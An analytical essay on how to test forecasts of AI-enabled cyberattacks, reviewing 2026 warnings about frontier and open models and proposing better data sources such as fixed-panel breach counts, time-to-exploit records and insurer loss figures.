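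The Five Eyes agencies wrote on 22 June 2026 that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations in "months". They were right about the direction. By November OpenAI's models had beaten a range that AISI, which follows these models more closely than most companies do, had expected to remain unbeaten for much longer. The agencies also look right if "months" referred to attacks, as many readers assumed, because the marked rise that the NCSC reported began in September. But "months" has no upper limit and the statement gave no quantity to measure, so the agencies took little risk of being wrong.

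Other warnings are harder to check against events. Lambert collected several from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" because attackers would have zero-days for nearly all software. Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could be severe", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

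Lambert treats the strongest warnings about open models as a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and expects it to fail. So far the evidence fits Lambert's description of an "acceleration" better than a step change, since most of the attacks that officials have described used known weaknesses rather than zero-days. But the April warnings were about losing control of the model immediately. By the time an open model could match it, defenders had spent months fixing flaws, so the autumn isn't a fair test of what would have happened in April. Lambert also admits to having left "fine" undefined, which makes the optimistic forecast as hard to test as a forecast of "disaster".

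A forecast that is still open has a clearer deadline. Lawson cites an Axios report from 9 October that AI companies expect a major event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. That gives a window from April to October 2027. Anyone scoring the forecast has to check the cause of an event as well as its effect. The outages of November 2026 disrupted banks and online services, much as the companies had imagined, but officials attributed them to maintenance and patching.

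Lawson is sceptical because similar scenarios go back thirty years. In 1996 RAND published an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. America is now at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks to have been Iran's least effective response so far. The example is a fair warning about vivid scenarios, though RAND was designing an exercise, not estimating how likely the attacks were. Thirty years of false alarms should lower the starting probability we give such scenarios, but a model can now take over a network for $168, which wasn't possible in 1996.

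The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, set a more public test by predicting an AI-enabled incident severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to hold an emergency meeting. A scheduled discussion, like the UN Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, would not count. Anyone can check whether an emergency meeting was held, but the test measures how governments react, so a modest attack during a diplomatic crisis might meet it while a much worse one by a criminal gang might not.

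### The data that would help most

The most useful missing figure is the number of successful break-ins each year at a fixed group of organisations whose monitoring doesn't change. Better detection, new reporting duties and duplicate reports would have little effect on that count. The group would have to include both well-run and neglected organisations, and investigators would record how each attacker got in and whether they used AI.

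The group of organisations would also have to be large. If 2% of organisations suffer a break-in each year, a group of 2,000 should have about 40 victims a year, and a doubling to 80 would be far outside the normal variation. In a group of 200, the same doubling would be from four to eight, and there is about a 5% chance of eight or more through bad luck alone.

Britain may soon be able to collect some of this evidence. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the government used frontier AI to search its own live networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. According to Martin, the NCSC now plans a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. If the centre searched the same organisations repeatedly and published how long serious flaws stayed open, outsiders could test whether defenders were catching up.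 The first year's total would be a poor guide because it would include flaws that had built up before the searches began.

A consistent record of the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack would be nearly as valuable, and probably cheaper. The NCSC was almost certain that this time would shrink, and much of the advice to install fixes within hours is based on the assumption that it has. The record should include flaws that nobody has exploited yet. If analysts average only the exploited ones, recent flaws will appear to be exploited sooner than they are, because the slower attacks on them haven't happened yet.

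Insurers could supply the missing figures on harm. They would need to publish losses as a share of the cover they sell, since total claims can double just because twice as many companies buy insurance. The figures would still leave out uninsured victims, such as many small organisations. For disasters that have never happened, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would partly be guesses, but regulators could compare them between companies and watch how they changed as open models improved.
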